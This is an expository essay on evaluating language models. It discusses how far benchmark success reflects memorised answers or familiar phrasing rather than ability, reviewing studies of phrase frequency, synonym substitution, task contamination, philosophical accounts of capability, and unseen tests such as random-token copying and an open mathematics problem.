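Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these are only correlations, so they also estimated the influence of individual documents. For each test question, they took 50 documents and compared the direction in which training on each document pushes the model's weights with the direction that would make the right answer more likely. Documents containing both phrases of a pair helped more than documents containing only the answer phrase, and the influence was largest on TriviaQA and smallest on translation.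 This supports the idea that the counted text contributes to the answers, though the method only approximates the effect of retraining without those documents.

They also had GPT-4o reword the instructions to use phrases that were either common or rare in the corpus. OLMo 7B, an earlier model in the OLMo family, answered 36.4% of the TriviaQA questions correctly with the common wording and 29.8% with the rare wording. On GSM8K, every model did better with the rare wording, but only by 0.1 to 1.6 points. Each benchmark and corpus had only one pair of instructions, so the TriviaQA difference could be due to something else about the wording.

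### Early and late in training

Models follow phrase frequencies most closely when they are small or early in training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes a GPT-2 model whose probabilities first came to resemble the frequencies of single words, then of two-word sequences, and so on up to sequences of at least five words. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that the correlation with five-word counts from Wikipedia was 0.57 for the Pythia model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion.

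Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed five Pythia models through training on the Pile. They measured distributional memorisation on TriviaQA as the correlation between each model's predictions and those of a simpler counting model, which predicts each token from the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the corpus. The correlation rose to a peak, then levelled off or fell slightly. Most of the improvement in TriviaQA accuracy came after the peak.

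If models got most of their correct answers by following phrase frequencies, we would expect accuracy to rise with reliance on those frequencies. However, 72% of the runs in the counting model were four tokens or shorter, so it mostly captures local phrasing. The task-gram model counts associations between phrases that are far apart in a document, and reliance on these may have kept growing.

### Swapping in rarer synonyms

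Rewording a question while keeping its meaning is a more direct test of reliance on phrasing. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, did this with two OLMo and two Pythia models, after measuring how common the original wording was. They looked up every seven-token run of a test item in the training corpus, scored each run from 1 to 10 by frequency, and averaged the scores. For questions with two options, they compared the popularity of the right and wrong options. The models did better on the more popular half of the items, by up to 20% on PIQA, but the difference was small on grammar tests.

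They then replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. For instance, "The woman was arrested. She committed assault" became "The woman was collared. She perpetrated assault". Accuracy fell on every task. The table shows the results for Pythia 6.9B, and its last column is calculated from them. Guessing scores 50% on all of these tasks except LAMBADA, where it scores almost 0%.

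| Task | Original | With synonyms | Share of the lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (likely causes and effects) | 80.0% | 58.0% | 73% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 75.2% | 62.6% | 50% |
| WinoGrande (whom or what a sentence refers to) | 60.7% | 56.4% | 41% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 67.1% | 48.9% | 27% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 87.2% | 74.7% | 34% |
| Verbs and their objects | 81.2% | 70.8% | 33% |
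| Determiner–noun agreement | 94.5% | 82.2% | 28% |

Ruzzetti and colleagues conclude that models over-rely on familiar wording, mainly in tasks that need knowledge of the world, and they treat WinoGrande as an exception because accuracy on it fell so little. But Pythia 6.9B started only 10.7 points above guessing on WinoGrande and lost 4.3 of those points. That is a larger share of its lead over guessing than it lost on any of the three grammar tasks in the table.

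Some of these drops probably occurred because the substitutions made questions awkward or changed their meaning. "Collared" is an odd word for a formal arrest, and in another example "explore that museum" became "search that museum", which means something else. Ruzzetti and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to check the sentence pairs, and it classified about 95% as having the same meaning. However, they had instructed it to accept synonyms and overlook unusual words.

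The swap causes a worse problem in LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the final word of a passage. In the published example, the swap changes that word from "registration" to "enrollment", so a model that answered "registration" would presumably be marked wrong, even though the writer used that word. The altered questions also have no human baseline, so nobody knows how much accuracy a competent English speaker would lose on them.

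Ruzzetti and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the test items. They gave each model the first half of an item to complete, and measured how predictable the whole text was to the model. Neither kind of score predicted which questions a model would get right, since a classifier using the scores did about as well as always guessing that the model would be correct. Popularity, however, did separate easier items from harder ones. They therefore treat popularity and memorisation as distinct, whereas Niu and colleagues use one term for both. Ruzzetti and colleagues also call for definitions between pure memorisation and pure generalisation.

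### The fourth problem and the 10,001st

A model can also become familiar with a type of question without having seen the questions in the test. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) distinguishes contamination with the test items themselves from task contamination, in which the corpus contains training examples of the same task.

They compared 12 models released between 2020 and 2023 on 16 classification tasks. Models were much more likely to beat a simple baseline that always gives the most common answer on datasets published before the models' training data was collected. On later datasets with no sign of contamination, they rarely beat it by a significant margin. The later tasks were not harder for models trained specifically on them, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the test items from older datasets may also be in the training data, and publication dates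 cannot separate the two kinds of contamination. The models are also far weaker than current ones, so the finding is now useful mainly as a warning about method.

Nwadike and colleagues illustrate task contamination with school mathematics. A model that has seen three problems of a certain kind may have to reason through the fourth. After 10,000 of them, it may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern, which they compare to muscle memory. They call this "comprehension", the same label they give to the association between "people" and "populated areas", and reserve "memorisation" for nearly exact recall.

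In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) do not regard it as malpractice for developers to prepare models for the kinds of task in a benchmark, just as we don't say that a pupil who gets better at mathematics by doing many exercises is cheating. But they say this preparation makes comparisons between models unfair. Newer models seem to get higher MMLU scores than older ones from the same amount of training computation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for the preparation, this advantage disappeared.

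Practice on a benchmark is a problem if it improves results only on that benchmark. In the experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, the gain of about 20 points on unseen MuSR items did not carry over to True Detective, a set of mystery stories, where accuracy stayed between 28% and 30%. They call this shallow generalisation. The evidence for it is weak, because guessing would give about 24% on True Detective, and a real improvement may not show on a test that is nearly impossible for the model.

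Another of their comparisons is directly relevant to the n-gram clause. They trained the model on the texts in its own corpus that were closest to the MuSR items without being duplicates. Accuracy was 66.0% before this training and 68.6% or 65.3% after it, depending on which part of the corpus the texts came from. They measured similarity by embeddings rather than shared n-grams, and even the closest matches to MuSR were not very close. Still, the results show that broadly similar text does not guarantee a benefit. By contrast, 10,000 problems of the same form give a model something it can reuse.

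### Whether following frequency is memorising

The case for Niu and colleagues' broad definition depends on the phrase model, which succeeds or fails according to how people usually write. If accuracy rises and falls with phrase frequency, the phrase model is an obvious explanation, but not the only one.

People's judgements also track frequency. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) recounts a 2003 finding by Keller and Lapata that people's plausibility judgements for common word pairs had a correlation of 0.6 with probabilities calculated from web text. Plausibility itself is a more likely explanation than memorisation, because people write more often about plausible things and also recognise them as plausible. Likewise, "mop up" appears near spills because people who spill things usually want to clean them up. A model that understood this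 perfectly would also give "mop up" a high probability.

In the 2003 study, the correlation was close to zero for rare word pairs. People might judge unfamiliar combinations by some means other than frequency, or counts of rare pairs might be too unreliable to predict anything.

Frequency can also help a model learn a real ability. Wang and colleagues' translation results may be an example. Larger models translated better into languages with more related phrase pairs in the Pile, but the probabilities they gave to particular phrases did not significantly follow the counts of those pairs. The models seem to have learned to translate from the additional text without repeating the most common pairings. Someone who looked only at accuracy and frequency would have called this memorisation.

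Even a strong correlation between phrase frequency and accuracy across a benchmark does not show how a model produced any one answer. Suppose a model gets 90% of commonly worded questions right and 70% of rarely worded ones. Three explanations fit these scores. The model may have an ability that works equally well on both kinds of question, with familiar phrasing adding the rest. Frequency would then account for 20 of every 90 correct answers to the commonly worded questions, but nobody could tell which 20. The commonly worded questions might instead be easier, in which case frequency might account for none of their correct answers. Or the model might use phrase associations throughout, and have weaker ones for rare wording.

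These objections undermine the inference from a frequency effect to memorisation, but the effect still matters to anyone who relies on the model. Whatever the cause, a model with those scores was 70% accurate on rare wording, and its overall average would overstate its expected accuracy there. Niu and colleagues themselves found that models follow a pattern in the prompt less reliably when it consists of rarer tokens. The cause does matter for predicting where else a model will fail. If a model fails because its vocabulary includes "arrested" but not "collared", plainer wording would fix the problem. Rewording will not help a model that can predict what people do after ordinary spills but cannot handle a spill that an insurer wants to photograph.

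The n-gram half of the definition is therefore too broad. It counts a success as memorisation if the model succeeds because similar text exists, but a model also needs similar text to learn an ability, and almost any English question has some if the n-grams are short enough. A narrower definition would count a success as memorisation only if the model keeps choosing the frequent phrase when a change in the situation makes that phrase wrong. Under this definition, a model that answers "mop up" for Alex and still answers "mop up" after the insurer's request was relying on the phrase. A model that changes its answer may still do better with common words than with rare ones. Testers can report that as a limit on its ability by giving separate scores for common and rare material.

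## What it means to have acquired an ability

A model can answer correctly without using either memory or an ability, for example by picking the shortest option. Niu and colleagues' contrast between memory and ability does not explain what it means to have an ability. Researchers who have tried to explain this disagree about whether a tester needs to know more than how often a model succeeds.

### Reliable success on new cases

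On the behavioural account, a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds over a specified range of new cases, however it manages this. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a numerical version. If P(q) is the probability that a model solves task q within a fixed computing budget, the model is capable of q only if

P(q) ≥ δ

where δ is the threshold for reliable success. With δ = 0.9, a program that guesses at random on a three-option question is not capable of answering it, although it will be right a third of the time. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) applies a similar idea to groups of similar test items, and treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance across such a group. A single wrong answer shows little, since the question may be ambiguous or the scoring program may have misread the reply.

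Whether a system has acquired an ability depends largely on the range of cases it can handle. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP returns stored measurements for a limited set of times. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%. But if LOOK-UP's table has entries for two and three seconds but none in between, it has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres.

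A tester can therefore tell the two programs apart by behaviour alone, as long as the test includes new times. It is harder to say how far the result extends. Chen and colleagues ask whether EQUATION, if it does well on objects falling in a vacuum, understands falling objects in general or only those in a vacuum.

### A table of every conversation

New cases expose LOOK-UP because its table has gaps. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) attacked the behavioural account with a machine whose table has no gaps. His target was a version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Because the judge might be gullible, Block removed the judge and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to a series of remarks, "whatever they may be".

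McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, describes how Block's machine works. Its programmers list every possible one-hour conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second line, B. When the judge then types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth line of one of those. The machine can handle anything the judge says, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system processes information, not only on what it does or would do.

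McDermott replies that the table need not come from programmers writing out conversations. Someone with an intelligent program could compute all its replies in advance and store them, which is a routine way to make software faster. It isn't obvious that storing the replies would remove the intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* also challenges Block, but attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes.

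McDermott's reply works only for a complete table, as he insists. An answer key to SocialIQA doesn't help with questions it doesn't contain, no matter how clever the person who compiled it was.

Nobody could build the complete table. Even if a judge could choose from only ten remarks at each of 30 turns, the table would have to cover 10³⁰ conversations, about 67 million billion for every token in Llama 3.1's training corpus. Copeland and Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, think this makes the machine irrelevant unless Turing meant to define thinking. A practical test only has to work in the actual world, where no such machine exists.

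A language model can't have stored an answer to everything a user might say, but it could easily store all the answers to a fixed benchmark such as SocialIQA. The recall model is a small version of Block's machine, and a tester who only asks questions from its table will never notice that it is looking up the answers.

The size argument also does not rule out the phrase model. Dowe and Hajek would require a program to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress what it knows about the world. Llama 3.1 405B meets this requirement, with about 37 training tokens for each of its weights. But a model can also compress text by storing associations between phrases, and only questions like the one about the insurer would show that it relies on them.

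### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that reliable success can be a coincidence. Their example is Kevin, who correctly sorts a collection of vases into Ming originals and forgeries. He may have seen all of them before and memorised the labels, or he may be picking out the vases in the worst condition, which happen to be the forgeries. In either case, his success doesn't show that he can detect a forgery.

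Failure can also mislead, because Kevin might know his vases but do badly in poor light. A language model's performance similarly depends on the prompt, the rule for choosing tokens and the other conditions of the test. Harding and Sharadin therefore propose that a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

They use "try" in a thin sense that involves no will or intention. A model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They suggest a behavioural test with two parts:

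- The output changes when the tester makes a change that is relevant to the task.
- The output stays the same when the tester makes a change that is irrelevant to it.

Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. If the user changes 23 to 24 and the model still answers 57, it was following the instruction instead of adding. A model that is adding should change its answer to 58, and should still answer 57 if the user rewords the original question as "the sum of 23 and 34".

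The first condition should apply only to changes that alter the right answer. If 23 + 34 is changed to 24 + 33, for example, a model that adds correctly will still answer 57.

In the Alex question, the insurer's request to leave the kitchen alone is relevant, but Alex's name is not. A model that answers "mop up" in all three versions was not trying to work out what Alex wants. Harding and Sharadin would discard its answer and judge the model only on the questions where it does try. This could overstate the model's ability. A model that tries on 10 questions out of 100 and gets nine of them right would score 90%, even if it got the other 90 answers from familiar phrases. Harding and Sharadin advise caution in such cases but do not say how many discarded answers are too many.

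A more serious problem is that a model that has memorised a complete table of answers would pass the test. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could memorise all their sums and respond correctly to every change. Harding and Sharadin accept this consequence, at least for Kevin. They think it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase in existence. They also allow that a contaminated model has an ability, though one limited to settings where it has already seen every question. Readers who agree with Block will think that this uses the word "ability" too loosely.

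The tester must also know which changes are relevant. That is easy for addition, but people could reasonably disagree about whether Alex would want something else if the spill were in a friend's kitchen. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input may be relevant. They also say that no behavioural test can distinguish two abilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions, so testers may sometimes have to look inside the model.

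### The right kind of computation

On the process account, a correct answer demonstrates an ability only if the right kind of internal computation produced it. EQUATION represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP doesn't, so EQUATION's answers are better evidence of the ability on this account, even if both get every test answer right.

The issue has become more pressing with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes evidence that these steps are a poor guide to what happens inside the model. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Another team found that 30% to 60% of the steps hardly affected the answers to mathematics questions. Kambhampati suspects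 that these models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

Researchers can look for structure inside the network instead. Chen and colleagues mention a language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Researchers could recover the state of the board and the rules from its internal activity. A model trained on taxi routes predicted routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets.

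But we still need to say which computations are of the right kind. Block anticipated part of this objection. He thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved just like us but had quite different psychological mechanisms. He rules out the lookup table without requiring every mind to work like ours, but he doesn't settle the many cases in between. Finding the right structure in a model is also not enough, because the model may not use it. Chen and colleagues compare this to a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it.

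For social questions the standard is even less clear. A strict standard might require a model to represent Alex's wishes separately from what usually happens after spills. But many people who answer "mop up" probably rely on knowing what people do after a spill and don't consider what Alex wants, so a standard that disqualifies the phrase model for this could disqualify them too.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than why they can do it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied, in effect, that to trust models, people need them to give right answers for the right reasons, particularly when the results are hard to check. Her point doesn't depend on the process account. Even if having an ability means only succeeding reliably, a tester can try only a limited number of cases, and knowing how the model works helps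 to predict the rest. Studies of internal computation are therefore evidence about an ability, even if nobody has settled which computations are the right ones in general.

### Tests made for people

Exams for people rely on people making mistakes in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake every time, so an examiner can catch it with very few questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that the same exam may fail to catch a model's mistakes.

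They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets the whole keystone set right must therefore have understood the concept. Suppose some people think haikus follow the pattern 5-7-5 and everyone else thinks they follow 5-8-5. Asking whether one particular 5-7-5 poem is a haiku is then enough to tell the two groups apart. A model that calls any three-line poem a haiku would also pass, but it would be wrong about many other poems. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

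To measure it, they took 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly. In a separate test of incoherence, they asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later to judge their own output.

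| Test | Published rate | Share of wrong or inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example under set constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |
| Judge their own examples | 0.22 | 11% |

The first and last rates are twice the actual share of errors, because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled them so that 1 means no better than guessing. They scaled the result of their automated test in the same way. In that test, a model that had answered MMLU questions correctly wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. The grading conflicted with the intended answer about 31% of the time, which gives a scaled rate of 0.62. The researchers treat this rate as a lower bound, since the model's grading may also miss mistakes.

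The lack of a human comparison is the biggest weakness. A potemkin is supposed to be a combination of answers that no person would give, so it matters how often people who can define a concept fail to apply it. A student may define a Shakespearean sonnet correctly and still struggle to write one in iambic pentameter. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but we still don't know how many of the other failures were of that kind.

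A correct definition is also weak evidence of understanding in people, who can learn it by heart. The researchers checked this by simulating longer keystone sets that added several questions about using the concept. Models that passed these did only modestly better on ten further questions. But the definition of potemkin understanding is very strict, because a single wrong label makes f different from f*, so even a poet who miscounts a syllable once would not count as understanding haikus.

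Mancoridis and colleagues also claim more than their formal argument proves. They say that tests made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. The argument shows that this condition is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. A test only needs to detect the misunderstandings that models have, whether or not people share them. For example, a model that treated haikus as having four lines would have an unusual misunderstanding, but the question about the 5-7-5 poem would still reveal it.

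This weaker principle applies directly to memorisation. No person has read most of the public web, so exams for people contain few safeguards against a candidate who has.

### Whether a test measures what it names

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to language models by dividing a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a scoring method. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the scoring method counts answers that exactly match the correct ones. A score can accurately reflect how well a model performs the task and still provide little evidence about the phenomenon.

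Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the papers that introduced the benchmarks, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. About half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid, 32.4% compared models with people, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

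These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences. Still, errors of a few percentage points would not change the finding that many benchmarks lack an agreed definition of what they measure.

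Researchers need to define the ability being tested before they can tell whether memorisation invalidates a score. A model can legitimately answer a geography question by remembering the capital of France, but remembering the answers would invalidate a test of reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest that when researchers can't agree on what a phenomenon is, they should at least state what it isn't, for instance that repeating memorised answers isn't reasoning. They also recommend keeping some test items private and checking whether similar material is in common training corpora.

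They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are less comfortable with treating the scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. Testers need to try more kinds of new cases to support a claim about a broader ability.

### Extrapolation directed by context

A model might do more than repeat its training text and still lack a general ability to reason. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) defend this view in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* and call it context-directed extrapolation. On their account, models extend patterns from their training data to new cases, and the prompt determines which patterns they use. In a model that has only been pretrained, solved examples in the prompt select the patterns. After the model is trained on instructions, a plain request can also select them.

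The "stochastic parrot" in the title of Bonial and colleagues' paper is a well-known description of language models as systems that only produce likely next words. Bonial and colleagues think in-context learning refutes it. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a pretrained Llama 3 model answers 12, because the examples add an extra one to each sum. After reading one definition of the invented phrase "winking at pringles" (indulging in frivolity), models can also interpret it in sentences that no training corpus contained.

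Bonial and colleagues argue against general reasoning in models by citing Niu and colleagues' finding about rarer tokens and a 2023 study in which models had to spot a social blunder, such as telling a host who is serving apple pie that you dislike it. The best models scored 0.4, and children aged nine to eleven scored 0.82. Bonial and colleagues conclude that models can remember and understand, but can't apply what they know to a truly new kind of problem, as a linguist does when working out the parts of speech in an unfamiliar language.

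On this view, the model's response to Alex's case would fall between those of the phrase model and the ability model. The spill would lead it to patterns about cleaning, and the insurer's request could redirect it to patterns about claims and evidence. It should handle the change if its training text covers insurance well enough, and do worse if the change depends on a custom that people rarely write about.

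The limit Bonial and colleagues place on models looks too low for the best current ones, which are far stronger than the Flan-T5 models used in the social blunder study. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. Their claim excludes models that use tools, but Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model reasoned its way to the proof without relying on proof-checking software, so the result seems to fall within the claim's scope. Solving such a problem seems a clear case of applying knowledge to something new.

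Bonial and colleagues could reply that the proof, too, was an extrapolation from patterns in mathematical writing. That may be true, but it makes their position hard to test. They say their account would be incomplete if a model kept succeeding when the prompt ruled out any help from training patterns. Nobody can list all the patterns in trillions of tokens, so a defender could always suggest one that the tester had missed. One of their predictions also seems to be reversed. They expect changes that preserve the meaning of a task to matter more than changes that disrupt the cue for choosing a pattern, but a model that depends on such cues should perform worst when they are disrupted.

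Their advice to benchmark authors is more useful than the general theory. They ask authors to state whether a benchmark measures an ability or "task competence", which is performance in realistic settings even if familiar patterns partly explain it. The phrase model could be competent at questions about ordinary spills, and for some products that may be enough. Anyone who claims that a benchmark measures an ability should also include versions of its questions that keep most of the wording but reverse the right answer.

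## Testing with unseen and altered questions

Testers who suspect that a model is recalling answers usually either write questions it cannot have seen or alter questions it may have seen. They treat success on the new questions as evidence of an ability, and a lower score on the altered ones as evidence that the model had been recalling the answers. Success on new questions rules out recall of those questions, though it may prove little else. A lower score on altered questions is much harder to interpret.

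### Copying random tokens

Niu and colleagues built test items from randomly chosen tokens, so that no training corpus could contain them. Their simplest task is copying. In one example, the prompt is "Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids node", where "Yolk yes" is filler. The right next token is "struction", because it followed "Category 40 ids node" the first time.

Three harder tasks also use random tokens:

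- **Copying with gaps:** Extra tokens interrupt the pattern, and they are different each time it occurs.
- **Word index:** The model has to pick the word in a certain position. After "40 ids node -> ids; Tim crane yes -> crane; total mark Yolk ->", the answer is "mark".
- **Word content:** The model has to label a list according to a word it contains. If lists with "ids" have the label "gluten", a new list with "ids" should get it too.

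The other two tasks require the model to combine a pattern in the prompt with knowledge from training. In the translation task, the model sees pairs such as "cat -> Katze; owl -> Eule" and has to complete "dog ->". In the counterfactual task, the model is given a hypothetical in which Canada and Germany switch capitals, so Canada's is now Berlin, and has to name Germany's. The answer, Ottawa, is not in the prompt.

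Niu and colleagues tested ten Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion parameters) and four Llama models (1 to 8 billion) on 1,000 items per task. An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right token the highest probability. The table shows some of the results.

| Task and setting | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, 10-token pattern | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
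| Copying with 10-token gaps | 45.2% | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| First of four words | 61.9% | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Second of four words | 12.8% | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Third of four words | 23.3% | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Last of four words | 62.6% | 90.1% | 99.1% |
| Word content, no distractors | 97.5% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Word content, 10 distractors | 65.7% | 66.9% | 71.8% |

In the main copying experiments, where patterns had 5 to 20 tokens, every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters scored between 93% and 100%. The smallest model scored only 2% to 3%. Accuracy was far lower on the middle words of a list, where Pythia 12B did about as well as picking one of the four words at random.

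The models also copied common tokens more reliably than rare ones. Niu and colleagues estimated how common a token is from its position in the model's vocabulary, since the usual method of building a vocabulary adds frequent character sequences first. They then drew patterns from one stretch of 1,000 neighbouring positions at a time. For Pythia 12B, the correlation between position and accuracy was −0.76, so accuracy fell quite consistently as tokens became rarer. (The correlation does not show how far it fell.)

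### What the copying results rule out

Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not just memorisation. Even with only 10,000 tokens to choose from, there would be 10²⁰ possible five-token patterns, over 300 million times the number of tokens in Pythia's training run. An even better reason to accept their conclusion is that the answer itself is random. The model could not have learned from any text in the corpus, whether an exact copy or a similar n-gram, that "struction" comes next in this prompt. The result therefore rules out both kinds of memorisation in their definition.

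The models still learned how to copy during pretraining, though from other sequences. Web pages contain many repeated menus, quotations and pieces of code, so pretraining rewards a model for continuing a passage that has started to repeat.

Niu and colleagues also reject the idea that the models copy with a symbolic algorithm. They attribute this idea to Olsson and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that models that have seen A followed by B will predict B after the next A "regardless of what A and B are". Such a rule should work equally well for rare and common tokens, and a rule for picking the second word should work as well as one for picking the last.

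This evidence counts against a perfect rule, but the models could still be using an unreliable one. A model has had less training on rare tokens, so it may fail to recognise when one is repeated. Or it may apply the copying rule correctly, but a general preference for common tokens may override the result. People repeat lists of real words more accurately than lists of nonsense syllables, which doesn't show that they lack a general method for repeating lists. Niu and colleagues did not try to recover the exact procedure from inside the network, so their case against an algorithm is mainly behavioural. A useful next test would combine rare patterns with common answers, and common patterns with rare answers.

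Accuracy also depends on more than token frequency. It was higher for whole English words than for tokens from any stretch of the vocabulary, including the one with the most common tokens.

Models may sometimes fail to copy a pattern even though they are able to. When the repeated pattern was a single token, the closest match to Olsson and colleagues' rule, Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters scored only 38% to 83%. With ten tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.0% on such patterns and its chat version scored 39.6%. The chat version could still copy, since it scored 100% on 10-token patterns. In ordinary text, a word that occurs twice is usually followed by different words each time, so predicting a different continuation is often sensible. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the chat model may not have been trying to copy.

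Niu and colleagues expect the effect of token frequency to persist in larger models. In Pythia, the gap between common and rare tokens stabilised after about 20,000 of the 143,000 training steps and was similar at every model size. However, Llama 3.1 405B has over 30 times as many parameters as the largest model they tested, so their prediction is less certain than their finding in Pythia.

The results support Niu and colleagues' view that models have a general but imperfect ability to continue patterns. They reveal little about any particular benchmark score, because a model that copies nonsense perfectly can still have memorised the Alex question. Niu and colleagues themselves say that in-context learning and memorisation can occur together.

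### A problem with no published answer

The token-copying task is new to the model but trivial for a person. An open mathematical problem is a much harder unseen test, because nobody has written down a solution.

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but arranging them as two unit equilateral triangles with a shared side gives five. Paul Erdős used a grid to get at least n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a positive constant, and conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better. The exponent falls slowly towards 1 as n grows.

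In May 2026, the internal OpenAI model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The exponent therefore does not fall to 1, so the conjecture is false. Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians verified and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026).

The model could not have recalled this solution, because the problem had not been solved before. A forgotten paper is unlikely, since OpenAI quotes a 2005 book that calls this "possibly the best known" problem in its field. Familiar phrases would not have helped much either. Most mathematicians believed that the grid was essentially the best arrangement, so the phrase model would have favoured Erdős's answer. Guessing could not have produced the solution, as it might on a question with three options.

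The result doesn't show that the model worked without memory. Alon and colleagues say the argument depends on ideas that, at least in retrospect, go back to earlier mathematicians. Scientific American reports that the tools were not new, although their use on this problem appears to be. Several experts also told the magazine that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been richer than a counterexample, since such proofs usually need new insights. But human mathematicians also rely on remembered techniques, and the model still had to work out how to combine the ones it remembered.

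One success also doesn't show how often the model fails on problems of similar difficulty, which matters if having an ability means succeeding reliably. And it isn't evidence about other kinds of test, since the same model might have seen half of the SocialIQA questions in training.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a partial replication of OpenAI's proof. Its research team gave the same problem to a system of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft that took the same central approach as OpenAI's proof. The agents had no internet access, so they could not have looked up the published proof during the run. Whether Gemini could have learned it in training depends on when its training data ended. The team also already knew that the conjecture was false, and a hint of that in the prompt would have made the problem much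 easier.

An open problem works as an unseen test only until somebody publishes the answer. Training data with web pages from after May 2026 may include several explanations of the unit distance proof, so testers will need a steady supply of new problems. Erdős posed thousands of questions, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), answers to them account for AI's greatest successes in mathematics.

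### What a lower score means

For existing benchmarks, testers usually alter the questions. Suppose a model recalls a share r of the items and answers the rest with accuracy a. Its original score is

A = r + (1 − r)a

If an alteration prevents recall without making the questions any harder, the new score B equals a, and therefore

r = (A − B) / (1 − B)

A fall from 80% to 60% would mean that the model had recalled half of the items. But the same two scores could also come from a model that had recalled only 20% of the items, if the alteration made the questions harder. This would happen if a model with no memory of the questions fell from 75% to 60%, so that a was 0.75.

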